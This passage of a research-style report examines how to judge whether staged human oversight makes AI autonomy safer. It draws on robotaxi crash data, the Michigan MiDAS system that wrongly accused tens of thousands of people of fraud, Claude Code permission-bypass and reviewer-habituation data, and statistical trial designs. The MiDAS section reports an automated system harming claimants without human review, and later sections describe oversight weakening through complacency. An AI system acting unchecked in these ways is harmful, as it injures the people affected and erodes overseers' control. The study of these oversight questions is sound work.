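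That benchmark counts each crash once, although most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo cites national totals for 2022 of 10.5 million vehicles in police-reported crashes and 3.2 trillion miles driven, which means the average vehicle is in such a crash every 304,000 miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in 2.6 crashes over Tesla's 800,000 miles, not 1.6.

The benchmark also includes only crashes reported to the police. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to be reported, as in the IIHS study, its count would fall from 14 to about 3, close to the human figure. The true share is probably higher, because NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules for minor contacts in 2025. "Eight times" is therefore not a sound estimate, though Tesla's robotaxis may well have crashed more often than human drivers do.

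Outsiders can't settle the question by reading the crash reports, because Tesla redacts most of the detail, as TechSpot notes. The early reports also cover a supervised stage. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* lists nine crashes between July and November 2025, all with a monitor in the car, and no public record shows how many others the monitors prevented. By the summer of 2026, Tesla was reporting crashes of cars without monitors. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) describes two from one month, both caused when another driver hit a stationary robotaxi. Readers can't calculate a crash rate from these either without the mileage.

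Even the federal records use basic terms inconsistently. Jang found that Waymo records "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise recorded a remote operator. Of the crashes coded "none" between 2021 and 2024, 455 came from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a poor guide to severity, because companies collect cars that can't resume driving even when the damage is slight. The automated car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159.

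Comparing companies within one city at least removes the difference in roads. Chen and Shladover did this in San Francisco in 2024, with separate rates for Uber drivers, supervised automated cars, driverless Waymos and driverless Cruises. But each company chose when to remove its safety drivers, presumably when it thought its cars were ready. To isolate the effect of staging, one company would have to launch the same software gradually in some randomly chosen cities and all at once in others.

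### How MiDAS decided who had committed fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly and to recover the money. Until August 2015, the system could take a case from first suspicion to seized wages without any employee making a decision.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), describes the procedure. MiDAS compared what employers and claimants had reported, and when it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Under the agency's rules, claimants were treated as having committed fraud if they failed to answer within 10 days online or 14 by post, or if they ticked certain answers, even if they also said they had made an honest mistake. MiDAS then demanded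 repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the sum. If nobody appealed within 30 days, it could intercept tax refunds and garnish wages.

Many people didn't answer because they never saw the questionnaire. Some had stopped receiving benefits a year or more earlier and had moved or no longer checked their online account. The rule treated a failure to reach somebody as proof of guilt. It also hid the problem from the agency, because people who didn't know they had been accused couldn't complain.

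CSG, a consultancy that the agency had hired, proposed that MiDAS should only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. But under the same proposal, only examiners who disagreed with the computer would need a manager's approval, so approving a fraud accusation would have been easier than rejecting one. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

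MiDAS also lacked information that would have cleared people. It couldn't read some faxed and scanned documents, and the agency had lost or damaged older records while transferring them from its previous computer. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, in Government Technology, reports these details from appeal rulings and internal records that the Detroit Free Press obtained.

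### The error rates with and without staff

The state later reviewed its fraud findings from the period and published results for two groups of cases, all of which the computer had opened. The computer also decided the cases in the first group, while it referred those in the second to an investigator "for further review or action". The final figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

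| Review | How the agency decided | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Fully automated | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, partial | Some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Fully automated | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The widely quoted 93% figure comes from the first review, which a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database describes. That review covered only 22,427 of the automated cases. If the final total includes them, the state reversed about 75% of the remaining automated findings. Across both groups in the final review, it reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%.

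Automated findings were thus almost twice as likely to be reversed as those with some human involvement. This is one of the few large comparisons of more and less automated decisions in the same organisation, but the two groups may have contained different cases. The agency didn't publish how it chose which cases to refer. Some may have been referred because, according to the court record, some older questionnaires had handwritten answers that an employee had to enter. If claimants in the referred group had responded more often, their findings would have rested on better evidence from the start.

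The state's error rates, 85% for the automated group and 44% for the referred group, could differ this much even if the investigators improved no decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency was wrong about 90% of people who never answered and 40% of those who did, whoever made the decision. If 90% of the automated group and 8% of the referred group had never answered, the two groups would have the error rates the state found.

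The label "some human involvement" is also unreliable. Employees who decided cases applied the same rules as MiDAS, so they too treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. In the case of Michelle Davison, one of the people who sued, employees' names appear beside almost every step, yet the agency still found fraud after sending the questionnaire to an address that she said she had left. For another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the decision. But the final steps appear in the log under "batch", the system's name for its own automatic actions, and took place at night within seconds of each other.

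Even if the investigators caused the whole difference, 44% of findings still had to be reversed. That is a poor result for supervision, as one would expect if the reviewers had the same rules and incomplete files as the computer.

A reversal doesn't always mean the person was owed the money. The agency said that in most cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. In those cases the agency could be right to demand repayment even though the accusation and the penalty were wrong.

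The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for reversals in cases that involved staff. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over every week and concluded that the person had worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. The agency then reversed such findings unless the employer could supply weekly figures, so some reversals may have cleared people who had cheated.

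These reviews give no error rate for the manual system that MiDAS replaced, so we can't compare the two systems' error rates from them. In the year to September 2016, after the automated findings had ended, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed. But that figure covers disputes of every kind, and only those that people appealed.

### Following the money

The state refunded about $20.8 million, but that covered only money it had already collected. In the partial review, the agency owed a refund in 13% of the reversed cases, and those refunds averaged about $800. Many people in the other cases had lived with the debt but not yet paid any of it. MiDAS billed Patti Jo Cahoo $34,475, of which $28,380 was penalty, and she later filed for bankruptcy. The state took nearly $6,000 from Mendyk's wages and tax refunds over two years. Some people also faced criminal charges,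 which the state dropped in 2017, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

Compensation took much longer. The claimants' main lawsuit reached the state's highest court twice. A 2019 decision reduced the number of people who could be paid, as the State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged when it later announced a settlement. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the remaining claimants to seek damages, and three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

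About 3,200 people share the settlement, according to Bridge Michigan, or roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. The state had reversed findings in about 44,000 cases. A separate federal lawsuit against two of the agency's supervisors failed in 2023, when an appeals court ruled that they were immune (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw). The court based this in part on the fact that the state had notified the four remaining plaintiffs months or years before taking their money, which in principle gave them time to appeal.

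### How long the harm ran

MiDAS decided fraud cases on its own for 22 months, despite early warnings. On 29 April 2014 a judge threw out one finding and attributed it to "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". Other judges made similar rulings that summer. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). The agency ended automated findings on 7 August 2015, more than 15 months after the first ruling. If cases arrived at a steady rate, over 23,000 of the automated findings that the state later reversed were made after that ruling.

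The judges could correct only the cases that people brought to them. The agency could have stopped the rest at any time. When it finally did, it only had to switch off one function and return the decisions to its staff.

The same difference between correcting one case and stopping the system appears in the car records. A Tesla driver who takes over can prevent one crash, but only the company or a regulator can change every car. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same improperly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because both ran software that misjudged how the truck would move.

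| Event | First warning | What stopped it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian | Accident, 2 October 2023 | California suspends permits, 24 October 2023 | 3 weeks |
| Waymo cars hit a towed truck | Collisions, 11 December 2023 | Waymo updates its whole fleet by 12 January 2024 | 1 month |
| MiDAS accuses people wrongly | Judge's ruling, 29 April 2014 | Agency ends automated findings, 7 August 2015 | 15 months |
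| Tesla drivers misuse Autopilot | NHTSA opens investigation, August 2021 | Tesla recalls about 2 million cars, December 2023 | 28 months |

These are four well-known episodes, not a representative sample. The last row understates Tesla's delay, because fatal crashes had occurred years before the investigation, and in 2024 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had been enough. Still, the two quick responses each followed a visible accident for which the company was clearly accountable. With MiDAS and Autopilot, the operator could blame each case on a claimant who hadn't replied or a driver who hadn't watched the road.

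The fault in MiDAS was so common that even a small first stage could have exposed it. If the agency had checked 20 automated findings against the claimants' full files and spoken to each claimant, it could have expected to reverse about 17. But the examiner would have had to be free to look beyond the computer's rules. An examiner who only asked whether the claimant had returned the questionnaire on time would have approved nearly all 20, and that result would have seemed to justify a statewide launch.

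## Why systems that passed earlier stages look safer, and how to compare fairly

Staged systems reach full autonomy only if nobody withdraws them at an earlier stage. Systems given full autonomy from the start have not been filtered this way, so comparing the two groups can make staging look protective even if it prevented no harm.

### One hundred agents that never improve

Suppose 100 shops each install a refund agent. Half the agents have a 1% chance of a serious failure each month and the other half have a 10% chance, but nobody can tell them apart in advance. A shop withdraws its agent after a serious failure. No agent gets better or worse over time.

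| Month | Low-risk agents in use | High-risk agents in use | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 7 | 47 | 27 | 4.2% |
| 13 | 44 | 14 | 3.2% |
| 25 | 39 | 4 | 1.8% |

The average falls because the high-risk agents leave sooner. In month seven it is

(47.1 × 1% + 26.6 × 10%) ÷ (47.1 + 26.6) ≈ 4.2%.

Suppose these shops treated the first six months as a supervised stage and gave the surviving agents full autonomy in month seven, while another 100 shops gave identical agents full autonomy in month one. Each group loses about 42 agents in the first year after launch. A researcher who compares each group's first month of full autonomy, however, finds failure rates of 4.2% for the staged group and 5.5% for the other, and wrongly concludes that staging cut failures by 23%. The second group's rate also falls to 4.2% by month seven, because those shops withdraw failed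 agents too.

Epidemiologists call this kind of error immortal time bias. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, define immortal time as a period when the outcome cannot occur because of the study's design. Here it is the six months before promotion, since an agent had to survive them to count as staged. *Methodological biases in observational hospital studies of COVID-19 treatment effectiveness* describes two common ways of producing the bias. One is to leave out the time before treatment for the treated group only, as the researcher did here. The other is to count that time as time under treatment. A researcher would do this by counting from launch but labelling an agent "staged" only if it completed its stages, which leaves the 26 that failed under supervision out of the staged group.

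The changing mix of survivors is called depletion of susceptibles, and it misled doctors about hormone therapy. An observational study found less coronary heart disease among women who were already taking hormones than among women who weren't. A later randomised trial found that starting the therapy increased the risk. Other researchers reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who started the therapy with women who didn't, and found a similar increase. Women harmed soon after starting hormones were less likely to be in the first comparison.

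These errors can be large. Hansford and colleagues cite an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which a design with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning the outcome occurred at little more than half the rate with treatment. On the same data, a design that imitated a trial gave a hazard ratio of 1.12, which is no sign of benefit. They also cite a review of 200 observational drug studies, more than three-quarters of which had at least one avoidable bias of this general kind.

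### The benefit that the comparison misses

Staging can still reduce harm by exposing faulty systems while their errors affect few people. Suppose a serious failure harms 1,000 customers at full scale but 100 during the supervised stage, when the agent handles a tenth of the requests. Of the 42 staged agents that fail in the first year, 26 fail during the supervised stage and 15 after it (the counts are rounded). They harm about 17,800 customers, 57% fewer than the 41,600 harmed in the other group, even though the same number of agents fail in both groups.

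The comparison from month seven leaves out the harm that staging prevented, because it starts after the contained failures. It also makes staging appear to have lowered the failure rate, which would have fallen anyway.

This example assumed that handling a tenth of the requests reveals faults as quickly as handling all of them, which is true only of common faults. Suppose instead that handling a tenth of the requests cuts an agent's chance of failure to a tenth. Only 3 agents then fail in the first six months, so most of the high-risk ones reach full autonomy. In month seven the staged group has a failure rate of 5.4%, compared with 4.2% in the other group. A comparison that starts in month seven now makes staging look harmful, even though the staged group has fewer failures over the year (28 versus 42).

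Randomly assigning systems at launch would not prevent this error. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, show this with two hypothetical randomised trials of a breast cancer treatment. The groups start out alike, but the treatment affects who survives, so the failure rates after the first year describe different kinds of patients. They recommend comparing the share of patients who have survived to a given date, counting from the start of the trial. For AI agents, this means adding up all harm since launch, including harm from agents that their owners later withdrew.

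### Better models, easier tasks and luck

Staging can look effective simply because AI models improve over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A company that began a supervised stage in August and promoted its agent in December would probably have seen a large improvement even if nobody had learned anything from the supervision.

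Comparing both paths on the same calendar date removes most of this distortion. If the agent is at its worst in the first months, a company can still avoid some errors by keeping people in charge until a better model arrives, provided that its employees make fewer errors than the agent would.

Companies also tend to give systems autonomy on the easiest tasks first. Suppose the refund agent makes 1 error in 100 small requests and 5 in 100 large ones, and the shop receives equal numbers of each. During the first stage, when all its decisions are supervised, its error rate is 3%. When the shop lets it decide small requests alone, the error rate is 1% for autonomous decisions and rises to 5% for supervised ones. The agent is no more accurate than before on either kind of request, so comparing these rates would wrongly suggest that it works better without supervision.

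The distortion can also go the other way, making supervision look safer than it is because supervised work tends to be easier. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 87% of the actions its models took on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because nobody can approve every step of a long task. The mix of tasks also changes over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, so the same user's early and late sessions may involve different work.

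Luck matters most when the promotion rule relies on a short record. Suppose every agent makes 4 errors per 100 drafts on average, and managers promote those with fewer than 3 errors in a sample of 100. About 23% of the agents pass by chance. Their samples contain 1.6 errors on average, but after promotion they average 4 per 100 again, so they seem to get worse as soon as they have more autonomy. If managers repeat the test every month until an agent passes, about 80% of the agents pass within six months. If managers instead required fewer than 30 errors in a single sample of 1,000 drafts, only about 4% would pass.

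### Who is left after 750 sessions

Anthropic's study of Claude Code shows how hard it is to interpret growing autonomy outside an invented example. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions used full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns for people with about 10 sessions to around 9% for more experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does before it stops.)

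Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise reflects "a steady accumulation of trust", but it may also reflect that the heaviest users were readier to let an agent work alone from the beginning. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of new users are occasional users who choose automatic approval in 15% of their sessions, and 20% are enthusiasts who choose it in 40%. The average for new users is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20%. If only enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the average among users who get that far is 40%. These averages are close to Anthropic's figures, although nobody in the example changed their behaviour. Interruptions could rise for the same reason if occasional users interrupt in 4% of turns and enthusiasts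 in 9%.

Some evidence suggests that the mix of users affects these data. The longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that this larger and more varied group may have changed the distribution of turn lengths.

Bad experiences could also affect who remains in the group. A user whose files the agent deleted during an unsupervised session might go back to manual approval or stop using the agent, and the remaining users would then have had better luck on average. Anthropic could separate these effects from real changes in behaviour by examining the first 50 sessions of only those people who reached 750. If they used automatic approval in 20% of those early sessions, their behaviour did change.

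Some users probably did move from manual to automatic approval over time, because Claude Code then required manual approval by default and anyone who wanted automatic approval had to switch it on. But switching doesn't necessarily reflect growing trust. A user may take weeks to find the setting, or change it once and forget about it. Anthropic later reported that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some time bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. For any fixed group of users, that share can only rise, because it counts everyone who has ever done either.

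### Earned trust or complacency

If users did become more willing to let the agent work alone, interruptions may have risen without any increase in vigilance. A user who approves every action can object by refusing one, but a user with automatic approval can object only by interrupting, so interruptions may have replaced refusals. Anthropic's more reassuring interpretation, that users changed strategy from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, is also plausible.

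Interruption rates alone could understate how often users object, because users who see permission prompts can also object by refusing them. In Anthropic's later data, users refused 3% of permission prompts. If a turn contained three prompts and refusals were independent, about 9% of turns would include a refusal. A user who interrupted in 5% of turns and refused something in another 9% would object in 14% of turns, more often than a user who interrupted in 9% and never saw a prompt. Users also interrupt for different reasons. In a third of cases they supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they had received enough help.

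Following the same people over time gives better evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

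Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they approved more, but this is weak evidence that they read less carefully, because they have less to write about code they approve. Yu and colleagues cite the fall in comments as a reason to favour habituation, in which people stop looking closely after many uneventful reviews. From the first tenth of a person's reviews to the last, comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, while approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. If approvals came with no comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4, the rise in approvals alone would reduce comments from 1.01 to 0.81.

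The study also has no measure of code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. If the agents' code improved, approving more of it was sensible. But laboratory evidence makes some complacency likely. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer planted commands late in a session, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. To tell complacency from earned trust in real use, a company would have to plant equally difficult errors in a person's early and late reviews. If the trust is earned, the catch rate can fall, because checking a better agent less often can be reasonable, but the number of errors that get past both the agent and the reviewer should not rise.

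The success of people who grant more autonomy also doesn't show that others should copy them. In Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions, each instruction from a novice set off about 5 actions, while each one from an expert set off 12. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. Knowledge of the subject could explain both the greater autonomy and the better results, so a novice who let the agent run longer might only get more bad work.

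### Assigning the path at random

A trial could assign shops by coin toss to staged deployment or full autonomy from the start. Before the toss, the researcher records what each shop sells and how many errors its employees make, and sets the rule for promoting agents to the next stage. Both groups then receive every software update on the same day. At the end, the researcher compares the total harm since launch in the two groups, counting each shop in the group it was assigned to, even if it withdrew its agent or never promoted it.

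Both groups also need the same method of detecting harm. Employees on the staged path read the agent's drafts and would find errors that nobody notices on the other path. Auditors could correct for this by checking a random sample of completed decisions from every shop, without knowing which path each shop is on.

Randomised trials can be quick. Bojinov scheduled the whole Harvard trial of AI agents for ten days. Getting people to accept their random assignments over a longer period is harder. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this when it paid software developers to do randomly chosen tasks without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

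METR concluded that its results were an unreliable measure of AI's current effect on productivity and probably understated it. Managers convinced that autonomy is profitable could distort a trial of staged deployment in the same way, by refusing to join or by withholding their most suitable work. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse, so compensating shops for deploying AI more slowly might help.

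### Stepped-wedge trials

A company that can't introduce a system everywhere at once can use the delay to run a stepped-wedge trial. As *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains, every site starts without the intervention, and sites then adopt it in random order at regular intervals until all have it. Until then, researchers can compare sites that have switched with sites that are still waiting.

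They need to make this comparison within the same period. If the refund shops switch in November, comparing their results with October's would mix the agent's effect with that of the Christmas rush. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls comparisons between sites in one period "vertical" and before-and-after comparisons "horizontal", and stresses that researchers must control for changes over time.

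Hospitals are already testing AI by introducing it in steps. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a 12-month trial in four South Korean hospitals that finished recruiting in March 2026, with the first results due for submission in 2027. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a Brazilian trial that will introduce AI for reading chest X-rays in one group of cities after another. Both trials compare having the AI with not having it, so neither will show whether introducing it in steps was safer.

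A modified version could provide evidence on staging. Suppose 60 shops install the agent on the same day and are randomly assigned to six groups of ten. One group gives the agent full autonomy at once. The other five start under supervision and promote the agent to full autonomy after two, four, six, eight or ten months. After a year, the researcher compares total harm since launch across the groups, which shows both whether supervision helped and how long it was useful. Because these shops promote by date, the trial would measure the effect of supervised time but not the effect of a promotion rule. To measure that too, the researcher could add a group that promotes its agents only after they pass a test.

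### Learning from a staggered rollout

Researchers can sometimes learn from a rollout that nobody designed as an experiment. In *Generative AI at Work* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large US software company that introduced an AI assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant read each customer's chat and suggested replies the worker could send.

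Workers had to attend a three-hour training session before they could use the assistant, and only two people, who also had other jobs, ran the sessions. Managers usually sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customer service could continue. In an average team, the share of workers with the assistant rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. Much of the variation in when workers got the assistant therefore came from the training schedule, although managers chose who went when.

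Workers who never got the assistant solved 1.7 customer problems an hour, and those who had it solved 2.5. But the second group had already solved 2.0 an hour before getting it, so 0.3 of the gap of 0.8 was there from the start. The researchers therefore used a method called difference in differences:

effect = change among workers who got the assistant − change over the same months among workers without it.

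This removes constant differences between workers and changes that affect everybody, such as tax season. After also accounting for experience in the job, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gain of 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%, well under half of the raw gap. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. To check for managers choosing stronger workers first, they also made an estimate based on when each worker's team began to get access. That estimate was higher, at 0.55, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

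These results measure the assistant's effect and provide very little evidence about staging. The company expanded access in steps, but the assistant's autonomy never changed, because workers could always edit or ignore its suggestions. No group received an AI that answered customers alone, and the main outcome was productivity. However, the data give one reason to worry about growing reliance, because even the most skilled workers followed more suggestions over time, although the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their conversations.

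A similar study of autonomy would need companies to remove human approval on different dates for reasons unrelated to performance, such as a trainer's schedule. Promoting agents based on test results breaks this condition. In the earlier example of lucky promotion, the promoted agents go from 1.6 errors per 100 in the test to 4 afterwards, while those that failed go from 4.7 to 4. Difference in differences would attribute about 3 extra errors per 100 to autonomy, although it caused none. The method also needs a comparison group that is still waiting for the change, and Alibaba's trial at Taobao had no such group after two weeks.

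### Imitating a trial with existing records

When nobody has run a trial, researchers can describe the trial they would have run and imitate it using records of what companies did. *Implementation of the trial emulation approach in medical research* traces this framework to a 2016 proposal by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins. Researchers first write down which systems would qualify, what each deployment path involves, which harms count and when counting begins. They then find records that fit this description and adjust for known differences, such as the type of goods a shop sells.

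Researchers must count failures from the time a system qualifies and begins its deployment plan. When they compare staging with full autonomy, they can tell the plans apart at launch, because the settings show whether a person has to approve the agent's actions. Comparing a three-month supervised stage with a six-month one is harder, since both look the same at launch. An agent that fails in month two could have been on either plan, and a researcher who sorts agents by when they were promoted would leave this failure out.

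Hansford and colleagues explain a solution called clone-censor-weight. The researcher copies each agent's record and assigns one copy to each plan, so a failure in month two counts against both. If a shop promotes its agent after three months, the copy under the six-month plan leaves the analysis at that point, and if the shop keeps supervising, the other copy leaves. The copies that leave may differ from those that stay, so the researcher gives extra weight to the remaining copies that resemble the ones that left. If half of the jewellers' copies leave the six-month plan, for example, each remaining jeweller's copy counts twice.

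This method prevents immortal time bias, but it can't adjust for things nobody recorded, such as how careful the managers were. It also requires data that existing surveys and incident registries lack. The data must cover every agent from its launch date, with its tasks, model version and level of oversight each month, and the date and reason if its owner withdrew it. Companies that sell agent software, or insurers that cover it, would be best placed to collect this.

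### Where a trial is acceptable, and how large it must be

A trial is ethically defensible only if researchers are uncertain which path is better, a condition called equipoise. That condition probably holds for refunds on socks, because mistakes are small and a shop can find them by auditing its decisions and then repay the customer. Trials of coding agents that work on backed-up copies, or of agents that sort incoming messages, could also include a group with immediate autonomy. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took through its developer platform were irreversible, so much of agents' current work may be suitable for such trials, although one of Anthropic's own models classified the actions.

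Errors in prescriptions, driverless cars and fraud accusations are harder to put right, because compensation can't undo a death and may reach a wrongly accused person years later. The people at risk also often haven't agreed to take part. In these settings, researchers could compare shorter and longer supervised stages, or count the AI's errors on decisions that never take effect. Testing decisions without carrying them out measures the AI's accuracy safely, but can't show how customers or fraudsters would react to it.

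Many companies already grant AI systems full autonomy, so researchers could also make a trial acceptable by recruiting only companies that plan to do so anyway and randomly assigning half of them to a staged path. Nobody would then face an autonomous system because of the study. The University of Wisconsin's health system had a related justification for testing an AI that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, the health system had bought the software for clinical use regardless of the trial, and its ethics board treated the study as posing no more than minimal risk.

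Size is the greater obstacle for rare harms. Suppose full autonomy causes serious harm in 1 case in 10,000 and staging halves that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of cases needed on each path is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

With *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.0001 and *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.00005, *n* is about 470,000. Four shops with 10,000 requests a month each would handle that many in a year, but four per path would be far too few, because cases from the same shop aren't independent and one careless shop could decide the result. If the standard deviation of the true harm rate between shops equals its average, a standard correction raises the requirement to about 45 shops on each path for a year, which is feasible for a large software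 supplier. For a harm that occurs once in a million cases, the basic formula gives 47 million cases on each path, even before that correction.

Common errors are far easier to study. Detecting a fall from 2 wrong decisions in 100 to 1 in 100 takes about 2,300 cases on each path, before the correction for differences between shops. A trial of that size could show whether staging reduces ordinary mistakes, but it would probably include no cases of serious harm.
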